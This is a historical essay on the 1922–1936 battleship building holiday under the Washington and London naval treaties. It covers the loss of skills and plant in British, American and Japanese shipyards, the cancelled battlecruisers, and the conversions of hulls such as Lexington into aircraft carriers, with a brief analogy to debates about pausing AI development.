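# The battleship building holiday of 1922–1936 and its effects on shipyards, arms makers and ship design

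## What the treaty stopped, and what a battleship takes to build

The battleship building holiday was an agreed halt in the construction of new battleships and battlecruisers. The five leading naval powers kept it, with a few exceptions, from 1922 until the end of 1936. Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to the halt in the Washington Naval Treaty, signed on 6 February 1922, and prolonged it in the London Naval Treaty of 1930. A battleship was a heavily armoured ship built around a few very big guns, and it was the largest and most expensive weapon a state could buy. A battlecruiser had guns of similar size but usually gave up some armour for speed. Orders for such ships had supported industries from shipyards to steel forges since the 1880s.

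Britain came out of the First World War with nearly six times its pre-war public debt and could hardly afford to match the American and Japanese building programmes, according to *Planning and Profits*, Miller's (2015) thesis on the British naval arms industry. The American Congress did not much want to pay for a race either, and Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that a limit on his own fleet would also shrink the American one, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*.

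### The terms of the halt

The ban covered capital ships. *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), the American government's printed text of the treaty in Foreign Relations of the United States, defines a capital ship as any future warship, other than an aircraft carrier, of more than 10,000 tons or with a gun of more than 8 inches in calibre (the width of the bore). The negotiators devised a measure for this tonnage called standard displacement, which is the weight of the ship with crew, guns, ammunition and stores aboard, ready for sea, but without fuel or reserve boiler water. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), from the naval history blog Naval Gazing, explains that the American delegates did not want fuel to count because their ships had to carry enough of it for the Pacific.

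Each power gave up its building programme and agreed not to lay the keel of a new capital ship until 12 November 1931, ten years after the conference opened. From then on, a navy could replace a ship twenty years after her completion, and could lay the replacement's keel once the old ship reached seventeen. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun larger than 16 inches. The treaty limited total replacement tonnage to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy.

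The treaty allowed some exceptions. Britain could immediately build two new ships, Nelson and Rodney, because Japan was keeping the newly finished Mutsu and the United States was completing two ships already more than 90% built. France and Italy could lay down new tonnage in 1927, 1929 and 1931. Any power could immediately replace a ship it lost by accident. Navies could rebuild the ships they kept, but only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and they could add no more than 3,000 tons to each. They could also turn a couple of condemned hulls into aircraft carriers.

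The treaty left a good deal of naval work legal. Navies could build any number of cruisers of up to 10,000 tons with guns of up to 8 inches. Shipyards could still build for navies outside the treaty, within the same limits on size and guns. The treaty also did not forbid designing battleships or testing armour and guns on a range.

The ten years were only meant to be a gap before an orderly programme of replacement. The timetable in *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), the official British print from His Majesty's Stationery Office, allowed Britain and the United States to lay down ten ships each between 1931 and 1936, with three years from keel to completion. None of the twenty went ahead on that schedule. In Article 1 of the London treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*,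 the powers agreed not to use their rights to lay down replacement capital ships from 1931 to 1936 inclusive. France and Italy kept the right to build the tonnage they could have started in 1927 and 1929. For the three largest navies, the ban on new keels therefore ran without a break for almost fifteen years from the signing at Washington, with the British pair as the only exceptions.

The last six years of the holiday were arguably harsher than the first ten, because they prevented the ordinary replacement of old ships. The first ten had stopped the new ships prompted by the post-war race. Most of Britain's larger ships had entered service between 1915 and 1917, and Miller thinks it unlikely that the navy would have replaced them before the 1930s even without a treaty.

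The Washington treaty was to run until 31 December 1936, and to continue after that unless a power gave two years' notice to end it. Japan gave notice in December 1934. A second London treaty, signed in 1936, kept limits on size and guns but did not extend the halt in battleship building.

### From the hull to the fire control

The treaty's rules for scrapping ships are also a rough guide to what makes a battleship. To put a condemned ship out of action, a navy had to remove or destroy its guns, the revolving parts of its turrets, the machinery that worked the gun mountings, its fire-control instruments and range-finders, and either its side armour and conning tower (the armoured command post) or its main engines. The navy had six months to do this and another year to dispose of the hull.

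British industry was divided in much the same way. Miller writes that almost any merchant yard could build a hull, but only a few firms could make or fit the armour, high-powered engines, turrets and fire-control gear. He treats these parts as the industry's bottlenecks, the components in shortest supply, which determined how fast a ship could be built. In March 1933, eleven years into the halt, the government's supply planners listed the British firms the navy could call on. The counts below come from Miller's reprint of that list.

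| Part | Firms on the 1933 list | Civilian work for the same plant |
|---|---|---|
| Hull | 11 | Liners and cargo ships |
| Engines | 13 | Engines for merchant ships |
| Armour plate | 3 | Almost none |
| Guns | 2, besides the state's Royal Arsenal | Some for the forges, little for the finishing shops |
| Turret mountings | 1 | None |

**Hull.** Building a naval hull is basically the same job as building a merchant hull of similar size, according to Hornby (1958) in *Factories and Plant*, the official history of Britain's war factories. Fitting out, the work of installing everything inside, is far more complicated in a warship. The count of eleven firms also overstates the capacity to build battleships, since some of them, such as Thornycroft and White, specialised in destroyers and other small vessels. The state's own yards, the Royal Dockyards, had built many of the older battleships, but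 by the 1930s they could no longer take a ship of modern size. Miller estimates that a capital ship ordered in 1922 would have kept one yard in work until 1926. That fits the treaty's timetable of three years from keel to completion, with some months added beforehand for drawings and materials.

**Engines.** Battleships and battlecruisers needed the most powerful machinery afloat. Naval and merchant engine-building shared many skills, and ideas passed between them. The shipbuilder J. E. Thornycroft told readers of *The Times* in 1933 that his firm had developed its water-tube boiler while trying to make safer and faster boats, and that it was adopted for naval vessels because it was efficient. An engine works therefore had civilian customers in principle, but not necessarily enough of them. After the war, the Clyde shipbuilders looked for profitable work for capacity designed for warships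 and warship engines, but Peebles (1986), in *Warship Building on the Clyde*, concludes that finding it "proved to be impossible". This does not really contradict Hornby, because a slipway or engine shop can be technically fit for merchant work and still stand empty when merchant yards are competing for the same few orders.

**Armour plate** is thick alloy steel, usually with a hardened face, and making it takes special plant in addition to an ordinary steelworks. Britain had once had five armour firms with a combined capacity of more than 60,000 tons. By 1933 there were three: Beardmore in Glasgow, Firth-Brown, and the English Steel Corporation. The Royal Arsenal at Woolwich, the state's main arms factory, did not make armour, so the navy had no supplier of its own. The only other significant customers were military, and they needed little. Beardmore's forges also supplied the army with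 plate for light tanks, which weighed only about five tons each.

A heavy gun begins as a large steel forging, which other specialists then machine and assemble. The forge has some civilian use, as at Vickers, the largest of the arms firms, which made shafts for ships as well as forgings for guns. The finishing shops have much less civilian use. The government helped create Britain's capacity for the heaviest forgings in 1884 by offering large orders to four steel firms to persuade them to install the plant. In 1933 the planners could name only Vickers-Armstrong and Beardmore as private makers of guns, and Beardmore had by then shrunk to what they called a nucleus. Woolwich, the third source, also had to supply the army.

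A gun mounting is the rotating machinery that carries, aims and loads the guns, including the turret above deck and the hoists that bring up shells and charges from below. Makers needed enormous pits to build mountings. Miller cites the historian Clive Trebilcock's comparison that the ability to build a revolving battleship turret before 1914 was about as rare as the ability to build spacecraft seventy years later. In 1882 the government decided to leave all the large fixed mountings to private firms. By 1933 only Vickers-Armstrong made them, and no civilian product needed anything like the same plant.

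Mountings were also slow to make. A heavy turreted mounting took three years, and Hornby adds that such items often took much longer than the hull. Because the treaty allowed three years for a complete ship, the navy had to order the turrets by the day it laid the keel, and preferably earlier. Finishing the hull early did not complete the ship any sooner if the turrets weren't ready.

**Fire control** is the set of range-finders and calculating instruments that gunners use to work out where to point the guns when both ships are moving and the target may be many miles away. Making these instruments is delicate work, but newcomers could learn it. When the Admiralty, the ministry that ran the Royal Navy, needed more of them from 1935 onwards, it brought in new firms. It looked for firms with spare workers and floor space, and spent mostly on equipment and little on new buildings. For the heaviest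 turrets, it had to go back to the old armament works.

The difficulty of building a warship was reflected in her price, up to 40% of which could be for turrets and guns. Miller compares two ships of similar size from the same yard, John Brown of Clydebank. The cruiser HMS Southampton cost a little over £2 million in 1935, about 25 times as much as a cargo ship that cost £83,500 in 1936. Only half of the cruiser's cost, £1.07 million, was for the part that John Brown itself built, and the rest went on guns, armour and other items from elsewhere. Even so, the yard's own share was nearly thirteen times the price of the whole cargo ship. Doubling the size of a cargo ship added comparatively little to its price, whereas the price of a warship rose almost in proportion to her size. A battleship of the King George V class, which Britain ordered in the rearmament years, was four to five times as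 large as a cruiser and cost £7.5 million, almost four times as much.

Cancelling a battleship took away far more work than cancelling a freighter, and much of that work would have gone to firms that had no other use for the equipment it required. Cruisers could replace some of this work because they needed hulls, engines, fire control and smaller guns, but they did not need 16-inch guns, the turrets to carry them or the thickest armour.

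### What a pause can wear away

Three different things can decay while nobody is building battleships: plant, labour and design knowledge.

Plant means the slipways, furnaces, presses, cranes and pits. Whether it survives depends largely on whether anyone wants the space it occupies. Hornby observes that idle shipyards mostly kept their equipment, since nobody had another use for the site. Arms works fared worse, because their specialised machines soon decayed and firms that needed the room sold them. Plant is at least easy to count, and a government with money and time can replace it.

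Skilled workers are harder to keep in reserve. In 1920 Admiral David Beatty, the First Sea Lord and professional head of the Royal Navy, warned that "specially skilled labour, accustomed to special warship work, is being dispersed", and that the longer construction waited, the harder it would be to find such men again. Eustace Tennyson D'Eyncourt, the Director of Naval Construction, who was responsible for British warship design, warned of a serious shortage of trained shipbuilding staff and mechanics if naval building stopped altogether. Both men had an interest in more ships, and neither could have known how large the damage would be. But there was no precedent by which to judge their warnings, because for more than a third of a century naval orders had come often enough for private yards to keep their skilled workers and renew their machinery. According to Naval Gazing, Beatty argued unsuccessfully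 for continued building at a slower pace instead of the holiday.

Design offices hold most of the knowledge of how to design a warship. The Admiralty's own corps of naval constructors designed Britain's warships, and a government can keep such people employed for a tiny fraction of the price of a battleship. The treaty did not restrict drawing or testing, so a halt in building had least reason to harm this part of the industry. A less obvious danger was that designers whose ships were never built would not find out which of their ideas were wrong.

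Some of what workers and designers know is tacit knowledge, skill that people and teams hold but drawings and manuals do not fully record, so preserved machines and a full set of plans may not be enough to restart production. When the British navy ordered 14-inch and 16-inch guns again in the 1930s, Woolwich, Vickers and Beardmore all struggled to get production going, and Hornby writes that the art of manufacture seemed almost to have been lost. The makers needed some extra plant, but in his account that was not the main obstacle at the start. The 6-inch cruiser gun gave far less trouble because Woolwich and Vickers had kept up substantial capacity for it. This is one historian's judgement, and it does not clearly separate forgotten skill from worn-out shops, but the contrast is what one would expect if the know-how lasted only where there was work.

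This leads to two opposite predictions about the end of a pause. The first is based on erosion, the loss of plant, labour or knowledge during the pause, which makes work resume more slowly or less well than before. If erosion dominates, the first battleships after 1936 should be late, cost more than necessary, or have faults. These problems should be concentrated in armour, heavy guns and turrets, where there was no other work to keep people in practice.

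In the current debate about pausing AI development, "overhang" means unused potential that builds up when a technology stands still while its inputs keep improving, and that is released quickly once the pause ends. This could plausibly have happened with battleships. Navies kept building cruisers and shipping lines kept ordering liners throughout the halt, so boilers, engines and construction methods could all advance without any new battleships being built. If overhang was the dominant effect, the first battleships after the restart should be markedly better than those of 1922 and should have appeared quickly. The limits on size and guns that outlasted the halt would have prevented some of that improvement, which makes overhang harder to detect here than after a pause that ends with no rules.

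A whole ship can show both progress and decline, though a single part hardly can. A ship might have much better boilers than any afloat in 1922 and still spend a year at the quayside waiting for turrets. It can't join the fleet until its slowest part is ready, so one badly eroded trade can delay it however much the others have progressed.

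## Cancelled ships and vanished orders, 1921–1923

When the Washington conference opened on 12 November 1921, Britain, the United States and Japan had 25 capital ships on order or under construction, and Japan planned another eight. The treaty let the United States finish two of the 25 as battleships. Britain had not laid the keels of any of its ships, while the United States had spent $330 million on its own. Many American workers therefore lost their jobs, while many in Britain lost work they had been expecting for about a month.

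### The three programmes

The British ships were the four battlecruisers of the G3 class. Navy General Board, a naval history website, traces them to a £75 million programme that the Admiralty proposed in 1920 and the Cabinet held up for months. In August 1920 d'Eyncourt invited Vickers, Armstrong-Whitworth, Cammell Laird and John Brown to discuss the hulls, guns, machinery and armour, according to Corker's (2016) *The Business and Technology of the Sheffield Armaments Industry 1900-1930*. The orders came in October 1921, according to a minister's later statement in Hansard (1923), the official record of Parliament's debates. Navypedia, an online warship reference, lists one ship each for Beardmore, John Brown and Fairfield on the Clyde and Swan Hunter on the Tyne. Each ship would have displaced 48,400 tons, far above the 35,000-ton limit that the treaty later set. The Admiralty stopped the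 work within a week of the conference's opening and cancelled the ships in February 1922.

The American ships were part of an expansion programme begun in 1916. On the first day of the conference, Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes offered to scrap fifteen capital ships under construction, which would have totalled 618,000 tons when complete. He said they had already cost $330 million, according to a press cable kept by the National Library of New Zealand. The Spectator's *The Washington Conference* counted six battlecruisers and nine battleships, some already 60 to 80% complete. The final treaty allowed the United States to keep the battleships Colorado and West Virginia, which left thirteen to give up. On 8 February 1922, two days after the signing, Navy Secretary Edwin Denby suspended work on fourteen ships on President Harding's instructions, according to JFK+50's *In Anticipation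 of Naval Treaty Ratification* (2022). His order covered those thirteen and one ship that the navy was allowed to finish. Two of the battlecruisers later became aircraft carriers.

Japan was working towards an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight modern battlecruisers. According to Old Tokyo, a popular history site, a reluctant parliament accepted a plan in 1920 to complete the fleet by 1927. The treaty's table for Japan, reproduced on ibiblio, lists six unfinished ships to be given up: Kaga, Tosa, Amagi, Akagi, Takao and Atago. It also cancels eight that Japan had not yet laid down. As in America, two hulls became aircraft carriers.

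All three governments acted before the treaty bound them. It took effect on 17 August 1923, when the powers deposited their ratifications, according to the text in Foreign Relations of the United States. By then, work on the British battlecruisers had been stopped for 21 months. A summary from the time of ratification, in Utah Digital Newspapers, reported that Britain had also disabled eighteen old ships and sold seventeen of them, and that Japan had kept work on its new ships suspended since the signing.

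### The end of USS Washington

The battleship Washington was the closest to completion of the unfinished American ships that the treaty condemned. The New York Shipbuilding Corporation, a private firm, laid her keel at Camden, New Jersey, on 30 June 1919 and launched her on 1 September 1921. She was to carry eight 16-inch guns. She was 75.9% complete when work stopped on 8 February 1922, according to the US Navy's official history of the ship, *Washington (BB-47)* (Cressman 2016).

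The treaty allowed a navy to dispose of such a ship by breaking her up, sinking her or turning her into a target. The navy decided to test how much damage she could take. In November 1924 it attacked the hull with two torpedo warheads and three one-ton bombs that exploded close alongside, and she listed only three degrees. She stayed afloat after another 400 pounds of TNT exploded on board. Aircraft then dropped fourteen 14-inch shells on her from 4,000 feet, but only one went through. On 25 November the battleships New York and Texas sank her with gunfire.

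The navy concluded from the tests that future battleships needed more deck armour and a triple bottom. The ship never went to sea under her own power. Work on her had stopped when she was three-quarters built, so the men who built her got no practice in finishing a battleship.

### Britain loses its order book

According to Miller, naval orders in hand in British yards fell by 94%, from nearly £12 million before the negotiations to £721,000 six months after the signing. He thinks this understates the loss, because the navy had discussed many other contracts on which work had not begun. But much of the £12 million was presumably for the battlecruisers, and the yards had held those orders for only a few weeks. The fall is therefore a better measure of the work firms expected than of the work under way.

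By November 1921 Beardmore had received orders worth £4.2 million but had carried out only £11,000 of them, about a quarter of one per cent. It had relit the furnaces at its idle Parkhead steelworks in Glasgow only a few days before work was suspended. Papers Past's *Navy Building Stops*, a set of press cables from that month, reports that Beardmore closed the steelworks again, immediately affecting 3,000 men.

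John Brown began rebuilding its armour plant in Sheffield in 1920 to prepare for the orders. Its works committee wanted the plant to make 5,000 to 7,000 tons a year. In September 1921 the firm approved another £25,000 so that the plant could handle the size and weight of the new plates. In October it received an order for 9,700 tons of armour, enough for about two years, and an order for one of the four ships, to be built at its Clydebank yard. The navy suspended both orders in November, with "very disastrous results", according to the company's minutes. The company had lost its chance to recover its armour trade, which had fallen from £905,000 in 1914–15 to £71,000 in 1920–21, only 3% of the Sheffield works' sales that year.

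Cammell Laird's board took up a £250,000 scheme to modernise its armour department on 9 November 1921, three days before the conference opened. It abandoned the scheme in December. The company's chairman, William Lionel Hichens, told shareholders the following spring that the conference had "dashed our hopes to the ground". He said the company could not keep its armour shops idle for ten years, and he asked for a government subsidy.

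Vickers faced the same problem with the large expert staff it had kept for research and development. Corker quotes the company's official historian, J. D. Scott, as saying that the firm moved as many skilled men as it could to other work and then made what it called "a very large reduction". Scott thought the breaking up of an organisation was worse than the number of dismissals. A metallurgist who found another job kept his skills but no longer worked with the people who had made armour with him.

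About 40,000 people in Sheffield were already out of work when the battlecruiser orders arrived, and a slump in merchant shipping was cutting civilian orders. The treaty took away the work the city had just been promised, but it did not cause most of this unemployment.

Private firms bore most of the cuts in the Admiralty's spending on armaments. The Admiralty paid them £4.2 million in 1920–21 and £1.1 million in 1922–23, a fall of almost three-quarters. Spending at the government's own factories fell much less, from £1.8 million to £1.3 million. Corker takes these figures from the historian R. P. T. Davenport-Hines. They reflect the general reduction in the navy's budget as well as the cancellation of the battlecruisers.

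The government paid contractors for work already done. By March 1922 it had paid them £533,279 and was still negotiating the final settlement (Hansard, 8 March 1922). All but about £25,000 of this was for gun mountings, which their makers had to start early. Some of this spending was still useful because Nelson and Rodney needed the same type of mounting, though fewer of them. In July the government said it could also reuse some of the work on guns and armour (Hansard, 17 July 1922).

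However, the navy did not order Nelson and Rodney until December 1922, thirteen months after it had stopped the battlecruisers. That was a long time for an armour works to keep a trained workforce together with nothing else to make.

### Dismissals in America and Japan

Denby ordered immediate staff cuts at the navy yards in Philadelphia, New York, Norfolk and Mare Island in California, according to Papers Past's *Naval Reductions*. The navy laid off 1,350 people at the Naval Gun Shop in Washington on 9 February, the day after the suspension. A press photograph from the following day shows the shop idle, with unfinished 16-inch guns inside. The military history blog Last Stand on Zombie Island reproduces the photograph with its original caption in *100 Years Ago* (2022).

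In a letter to Harding reported in Utah Digital Newspapers, William H. Johnston, president of the machinists' union, protested that the navy had dismissed thousands of long-serving workers on barely an hour's notice. He wanted the government to speed up building of the auxiliary ships that the treaty still allowed, use the navy yards to make supplies for civilian departments, and take all arms manufacture away from private contractors. Johnston was arguing for his members, but his first two proposals were practical ways to keep a workforce together without building battleships.

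The Brooklyn Navy Yard had been building two of the condemned battleships, and it did not start another ship until October 1926, when it began the cruiser Pensacola, according to the Brooklyn Eagle's *On This Day in History, April 23* (2012). The navy's new ordnance plant in the Kanawha Valley, in West Virginia, also came to a halt. As in Sheffield, part of the loss was future work. According to the local history page *Hibernation*, thousands of promised jobs never appeared.

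The government owned the navy yards, so their workers could at least complain to the president. Private American steelmakers took a different position in public. According to a cable held by the National Library of New Zealand, one speaker said in November 1921 that he would gladly see the war-making machinery at the Bethlehem steelworks sunk to the bottom of the ocean if the conference could secure permanent peace. He said the industry would accept the loss, though nobody yet knew how large it would be.

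Japan moved more slowly. In October 1922, eight months after the signing, its navy announced that it would discharge 6,000 skilled workers at once and another 3,000 later. The Evening Post's *Naval Disarmament in Japan* (1922) adds that the authorities were paying bonuses and trying to help the men find other jobs. Private shipbuilding was already in recession, as it was in Britain, so there were fewer jobs for them there. The Uchida yard had closed in 1921 and laid off all its workers, according to the Kanagawa Prefectural Archives (2024).

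The following spring, *Japan's Unemployed* (Papers Past, 1923) reported 30,000 dismissals at arsenals in Tokyo and a demand from the workers for bonuses equal to two years' pay. The report blames the government's policy of reducing armaments but does not connect the arsenals to the navy, so the earlier figure of 9,000 is a much safer measure of the treaty's effect on Japanese naval employment.

### Warnings before the orders vanished

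Beatty's warning about the loss of skilled labour dates from 1920, when British shipyards were still close to full employment. D'Eyncourt had already raised the problem in a memorandum of September 1919, which Corker quotes. He wrote that armour demanded "the greatest skill" from the workers who handled the steel, as well as from chemists and metallurgists, and he expected Britain to fall behind without some provision for keeping that skill. Three weeks before the memorandum, the government had adopted the Ten Year Rule, instructing the armed services to assume in their planning that no major war would come for ten years.

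The two men feared more than an ordinary slump because, as Miller explains, even a recovery in merchant shipping would have left the specialised naval plant idle. They also doubted that ordinary yards could learn naval work quickly if the specialists went out of business. Both accepted that a treaty was the way to stop the American navy from overtaking Britain's, but they wanted enough replacement and repair work to keep the industry ready while the treaty lasted.

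The government had reasons to discount the warning that skilled men were already leaving the yards. The German fleet was gone, and interest on the war debt took about 40% of public spending during the 1920s. The navy's budget fell from £88.4 million in 1920–21 to £56.2 million in 1922–23. The yards also still had some naval work until late 1921, which made the warning easy to dismiss as self-interested.

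The arms firms partly foresaw the danger. In early 1915 John Brown's chairman, Lord Aberconway, predicted that it might be years after the war before any arms firm received a battleship order. Hichens began pressing the government in December 1918 to say which arms factories it wanted to keep. Hadfields, a Sheffield firm that made armour-piercing shells, suggested in 1919 that the Admiralty either pay it £50,000 a year or keep a fifth of its shell plant at work. The Admiralty instead extended the firm's old contract for six or twelve months at a time and let it lapse in 1922.

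Even so, Miller finds that until the treaty was nearly signed, the boards of the big shipbuilders did not seriously consider that they might lose almost all their naval orders for years. They were used to a rush of orders followed by a lean spell, and they expected Britain to keep replacing ships to stay ahead of the United States. The Admiralty knew more, having argued with the Treasury since 1920 about whether the country could afford new ships, but it did little to warn the firms. Miller points out that this is odd, because people often moved between the Admiralty and the firms. D'Eyncourt, for example, had worked for both Fairfield and Armstrong's. Miller concludes that the Admiralty was as naive as the industry, and that neither had seriously planned for the end of regular replacement orders.

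That may be a little hard on the firms. The government ordered the ships only weeks before the conference, and a board could reasonably take a firm order for two years of armour more seriously than a forecast about diplomacy. The Sheffield companies told reporters that they had not expected a decision so quickly. Still, everyone knew the conference was coming. When a minister could not tell Parliament what cancellation would cost, one member asked if he now wished he had listened to advice to postpone the ships, according to Hansard for 16 December 1921.

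## Unfinished hulls rebuilt as aircraft carriers, 1922–1930

The Washington treaty let each power keep two capital ships due for scrapping by rebuilding them as aircraft carriers, which had a long flat deck where aeroplanes could take off and land. Four of the five navies did so, and by 1930 they had seven carriers built this way. The conversions were at times the only big job left in the American yards that did them.

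### The conversion clause

The treaty gave carriers a separate allowance of 135,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 81,000 for Japan, and 60,000 each for France and Italy. An ordinary carrier could not exceed 27,000 tons. Under Article IX, as printed in Foreign Relations of the United States, each power could also build up to two carriers of no more than 33,000 tons each, and "in order to effect economy" it could convert them from ships it would otherwise have to scrap. These larger carriers could have no more than eight heavy guns, none above 8 inches. Naval Gazing explains that the gun limits were meant to stop anyone from building a battleship with a flight deck and calling it a carrier.

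The American navy expected to save nearly $5 million on each carrier, counting only spending from 1922 onwards, by converting unfinished battlecruisers. It estimated that a new carrier would cost $27.1 million, while finishing a battlecruiser hull as a carrier would cost $22.4 million on top of about $6.7 million already spent. The conversion cost more in total, but the $6.7 million was gone either way. There was also plenty of room for carriers under the treaty limits. Somogyi and Blanton (2022), in *The Washington Naval Treaty*, on the US Navy's history website, point out that the battleship allowances were mostly full and the carrier allowances mostly empty.

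Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the Assistant Secretary of the Navy, had proposed the 33,000-ton exception, but the American hulls needed about 36,000 tons. Halving the engine power would have saved enough weight but slowed the ships by about 7 knots (8 miles an hour), which the navy refused to accept. It relied instead on the extra 3,000 tons that the treaty allowed for protecting existing ships. The negotiators had apparently meant this for refits later in a ship's life. No other power challenged the American interpretation, and official papers continued to list the ships at 33,000 tons.

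The American General Board, a group of senior officers who advised the navy secretary on what ships to build, issued its requirements on 17 February 1922, only eleven days after the signing. The first drawing of the conversion, preserved in the Naval Historical Center's *U.S. AirPlane Carriers No. 1 & 2*, is dated 18 February. On 20 February, the House Committee on Naval Affairs (1922) opened hearings on the plan, with Roosevelt and several of the navy's bureau chiefs as witnesses.

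### Lexington, from battlecruiser to carrier

The Fore River yard at Quincy, Massachusetts, got the contract for the battlecruiser Lexington in April 1917 but did almost no work on her during the war because the navy needed other types more urgently. It laid her keel in January 1921. She was about one-third complete when work stopped in February 1922, according to the Senate Committee on Naval Affairs report *To Authorize an Increase in the Limit of Cost of Certain Naval Vessels* (1927). Congress authorised her conversion to a carrier on 1 July, but the yard did not have a revised contract until 2 November, almost nine months after work stopped. It launched her in October 1925, and she entered service on 14 December 1927. Her sister Saratoga, built by New York Shipbuilding at Camden, had entered service a month earlier.

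The designers kept the hull and the engines. In most large warships of the time, gears connected the steam turbines to the propeller shafts. In Lexington the turbines drove generators, which powered electric motors on the shafts. The navy had chosen this turbo-electric system for the battlecruisers because American firms struggled to make geared turbines big enough. Each motor was about five times the size of any earlier electric motor. Unlike the engines of the battleship Washington, these were tested at sea. They were designed to produce 180,000 horsepower, but on trials in 1928 both ships exceeded 202,000 and reached 34.5 knots. Lexington also supplied electricity to the city of Tacoma during a drought in the winter of 1929–30.

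Lexington was designed as a battlecruiser with eight 16-inch guns, in turrets with 11 inches of armour on the front. When she was rebuilt as a carrier, she received eight 8-inch guns instead, in turrets with three-quarters of an inch of armour. She kept a belt of side armour 5 to 7 inches thick. The conversion therefore gave a lot of work to the hull and engine trades and some to the armour makers, but none to the makers of the biggest guns and their mountings.

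Almost everything above the old hull was new. The navy's designers had begun sketching a carrier in February 1921, nine months before the conference, according to *Langley, Lex and Sara*, MacDonald's 1962 history for the magazine Naval Aviation News. Ernest Perham, one of the draftsmen, reported in October 1922 that they had drawn eighteen schemes for storing aircraft in the hangar and that even the latest was still in pencil. They had no data and no earlier ship to copy, and they didn't know how big the aircraft would be. One early scheme assumed a maximum wingspan of 70 feet, the next 60, and a later one 50 with folding wingtips. For the lifts, they considered wire ropes and then giant screws before the Otis Elevator Company recommended hydraulic plungers.

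Smoke was a harder problem. The designers wanted a flight deck with nothing on it, but the ship's sixteen boilers needed an outlet for their exhaust. Wind-tunnel tests showed that without a funnel, even a slight crosswind would draw the gases along the ship's side and over the deck, where pilots would be landing. The designers therefore added an "island", a funnel and bridge at the starboard edge of the deck. The navy approved it in July 1921, also before the conference.

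Compared with a carrier designed from scratch, the converted ship had 16% less hangar space and a narrower deck towards the stern, and it was half a knot slower. But it had better protection against torpedoes and more room for bombs.

### Paying for a half-empty yard

Congress at first kept the $23 million limit it had set for each battlecruiser, including money already spent, because it expected wages and prices to fall. They rose instead, and Congress raised the limit to $34 million in February 1925, when the ships were a little over half complete. In 1927 the Senate committee recommended $40 million. MacDonald gives the final figures as $45.95 million for Lexington and $43.86 million for Saratoga.

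The navy had little bargaining power. The hulls were on the builders' slipways, so no other yard could compete for them, and the builders would not name a fixed price for work whose cost nobody could estimate. The navy had to pay whatever the work cost plus a fee of $2 million per ship. It also kept adding equipment as it learned more about operating aircraft at sea.

But the committee attributed most of the increase after 1925 to the slump in shipbuilding. For long periods the carriers were the only important jobs in yards equipped for much more, so each ship had to bear a larger share of the yard's overheads. The yards also found it harder to use their workers efficiently because they had no other ship to move them to. Fore River had fourteen building slips, according to Marine Review (1929), and Lexington had needed only one of them. Part of her price was in effect a retainer that kept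 the yard's plant and trained staff ready while there was little work. Nobody had planned this, and the navy had no say in which skills the payment preserved.

Lexington cost over 50 percent more than the $29.1 million first estimated for a conversion, including the earlier spending. A new carrier would have been built at the same wages and in the same empty yards, so the overrun does not make the conversion a bad bargain.

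### Japan, France and Britain

| Ship | Begun as | In service as a carrier | Displacement, tons | Speed, knots | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexington, Saratoga | Battlecruisers | 1927 | 36,000 | 33 | 78 |
| Akagi (as rebuilt by 1938) | Battlecruiser | 1927 | 36,500 | 31.5 | 66, plus 25 in reserve |
| Kaga (as rebuilt by 1935) | Battleship | 1929 | 38,200 | 28 | 72, plus 18 in reserve |
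| Béarn | Battleship | 1927 | 22,100 | 21.5 | 32 |
| Courageous, Glorious | Finished warships | 1928, 1930 | 24,200 at normal load | 30 | 48 |

Japan chose to convert two battlecruisers, Akagi and Amagi. The great earthquake of September 1923 wrecked Amagi's hull at Yokosuka, and Japan replaced her with Kaga, a battleship launched five days after the Washington conference opened. Each conversion cost 53 million yen, about $36 million. The navy's arsenals at Kure and Yokosuka did most of the work, while the navy was discharging thousands of skilled men.

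The American list of the world's carriers, included in the Senate report, puts both Japanese ships at 26,900 tons, just under the ordinary limit. At that size, they were allowed ten 8-inch guns instead of eight, and Japan fitted all ten. Kaga later reached 38,200 tons, which was over the treaty's maximum even with the extra 3,000 tons for protection.

Akagi and Kaga first had three flight decks arranged like steps at the bow. Aircraft landed on the long upper deck. The two short decks below opened straight out of the hangars, so planes could take off without going up in a lift. This worked only with light aircraft that needed a very short run. By the 1930s aircraft were too heavy for it, and Japan spent almost two years rebuilding Kaga and almost three rebuilding Akagi with a single long deck. Britain's Courageous and Glorious had a similar but simpler layout, with one short take-off deck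 below the main one.

France converted the unfinished battleship Béarn, laid down in January 1914. At 22,100 tons, it did not need the special size allowance. It kept a battleship's modest speed, about 12 knots less than Lexington's, and was obsolete by the mid-1930s. Carriers need speed to keep up with a fast fleet and to create wind over the deck for take-off, and battlecruisers had it. The examples of Béarn and Kaga suggest that it mattered a great deal which hulls a navy had available in 1922.

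Britain had no unfinished hulls to convert, since it had cancelled its four battlecruisers before laying their keels. Instead it converted Courageous and Glorious, two fast, thinly armoured ships completed during the First World War with four 15-inch guns each. They were not on the treaty's list of capital ships that Britain could keep. The Admiralty began the work in 1924 in its own dockyards, so the conversions did little to help the private firms that had lost the battlecruiser orders. As carriers, the ships each had sixteen 4.7-inch anti-aircraft guns and no 8-inch guns.

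### Guns, aircraft and the 1929 exercise

The American navy had argued over Lexington's guns before it had any experience with carriers. In January 1922 its new Bureau of Aeronautics wanted 6-inch guns instead of 8-inch ones and no anti-aircraft guns, because it thought a carrier's own aircraft should defend her. The General Board replied in April that the aircraft might be away on a mission when an attack came, or unable to fly at night or in bad weather. It added that guns would be easy to remove from a finished ship but hard to add.

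Both sides were partly right. Firing the 8-inch guns across the flight deck would probably have damaged it, and the navy removed them in 1942. The carriers never had enough anti-aircraft guns during the war.

In January 1929 the navy tested its two new carriers on opposite sides of a mock war over the Panama Canal, described in the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Fleet Problem IX* (2019). Lexington was with the defenders and Saratoga with the attackers, led by Admiral William Pratt. Pratt wanted to take his striking force, including battleships and destroyers, on a roundabout route by the Galápagos Islands, but the navy could not afford fuel for all the destroyers. Rear Admiral Joseph Reeves, who commanded the attackers' aircraft, suggested sending Saratoga with a single cruiser.

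Before dawn on 26 January, Saratoga began launching about 70 aircraft from 140 miles away. They reached the canal at around seven o'clock and took the defenders by surprise, and the umpires ruled that they had destroyed two sets of locks. Saratoga's battlecruiser engines made the high-speed approach possible. Langley, a small experimental carrier converted from a collier, would have been too slow at 14 knots.

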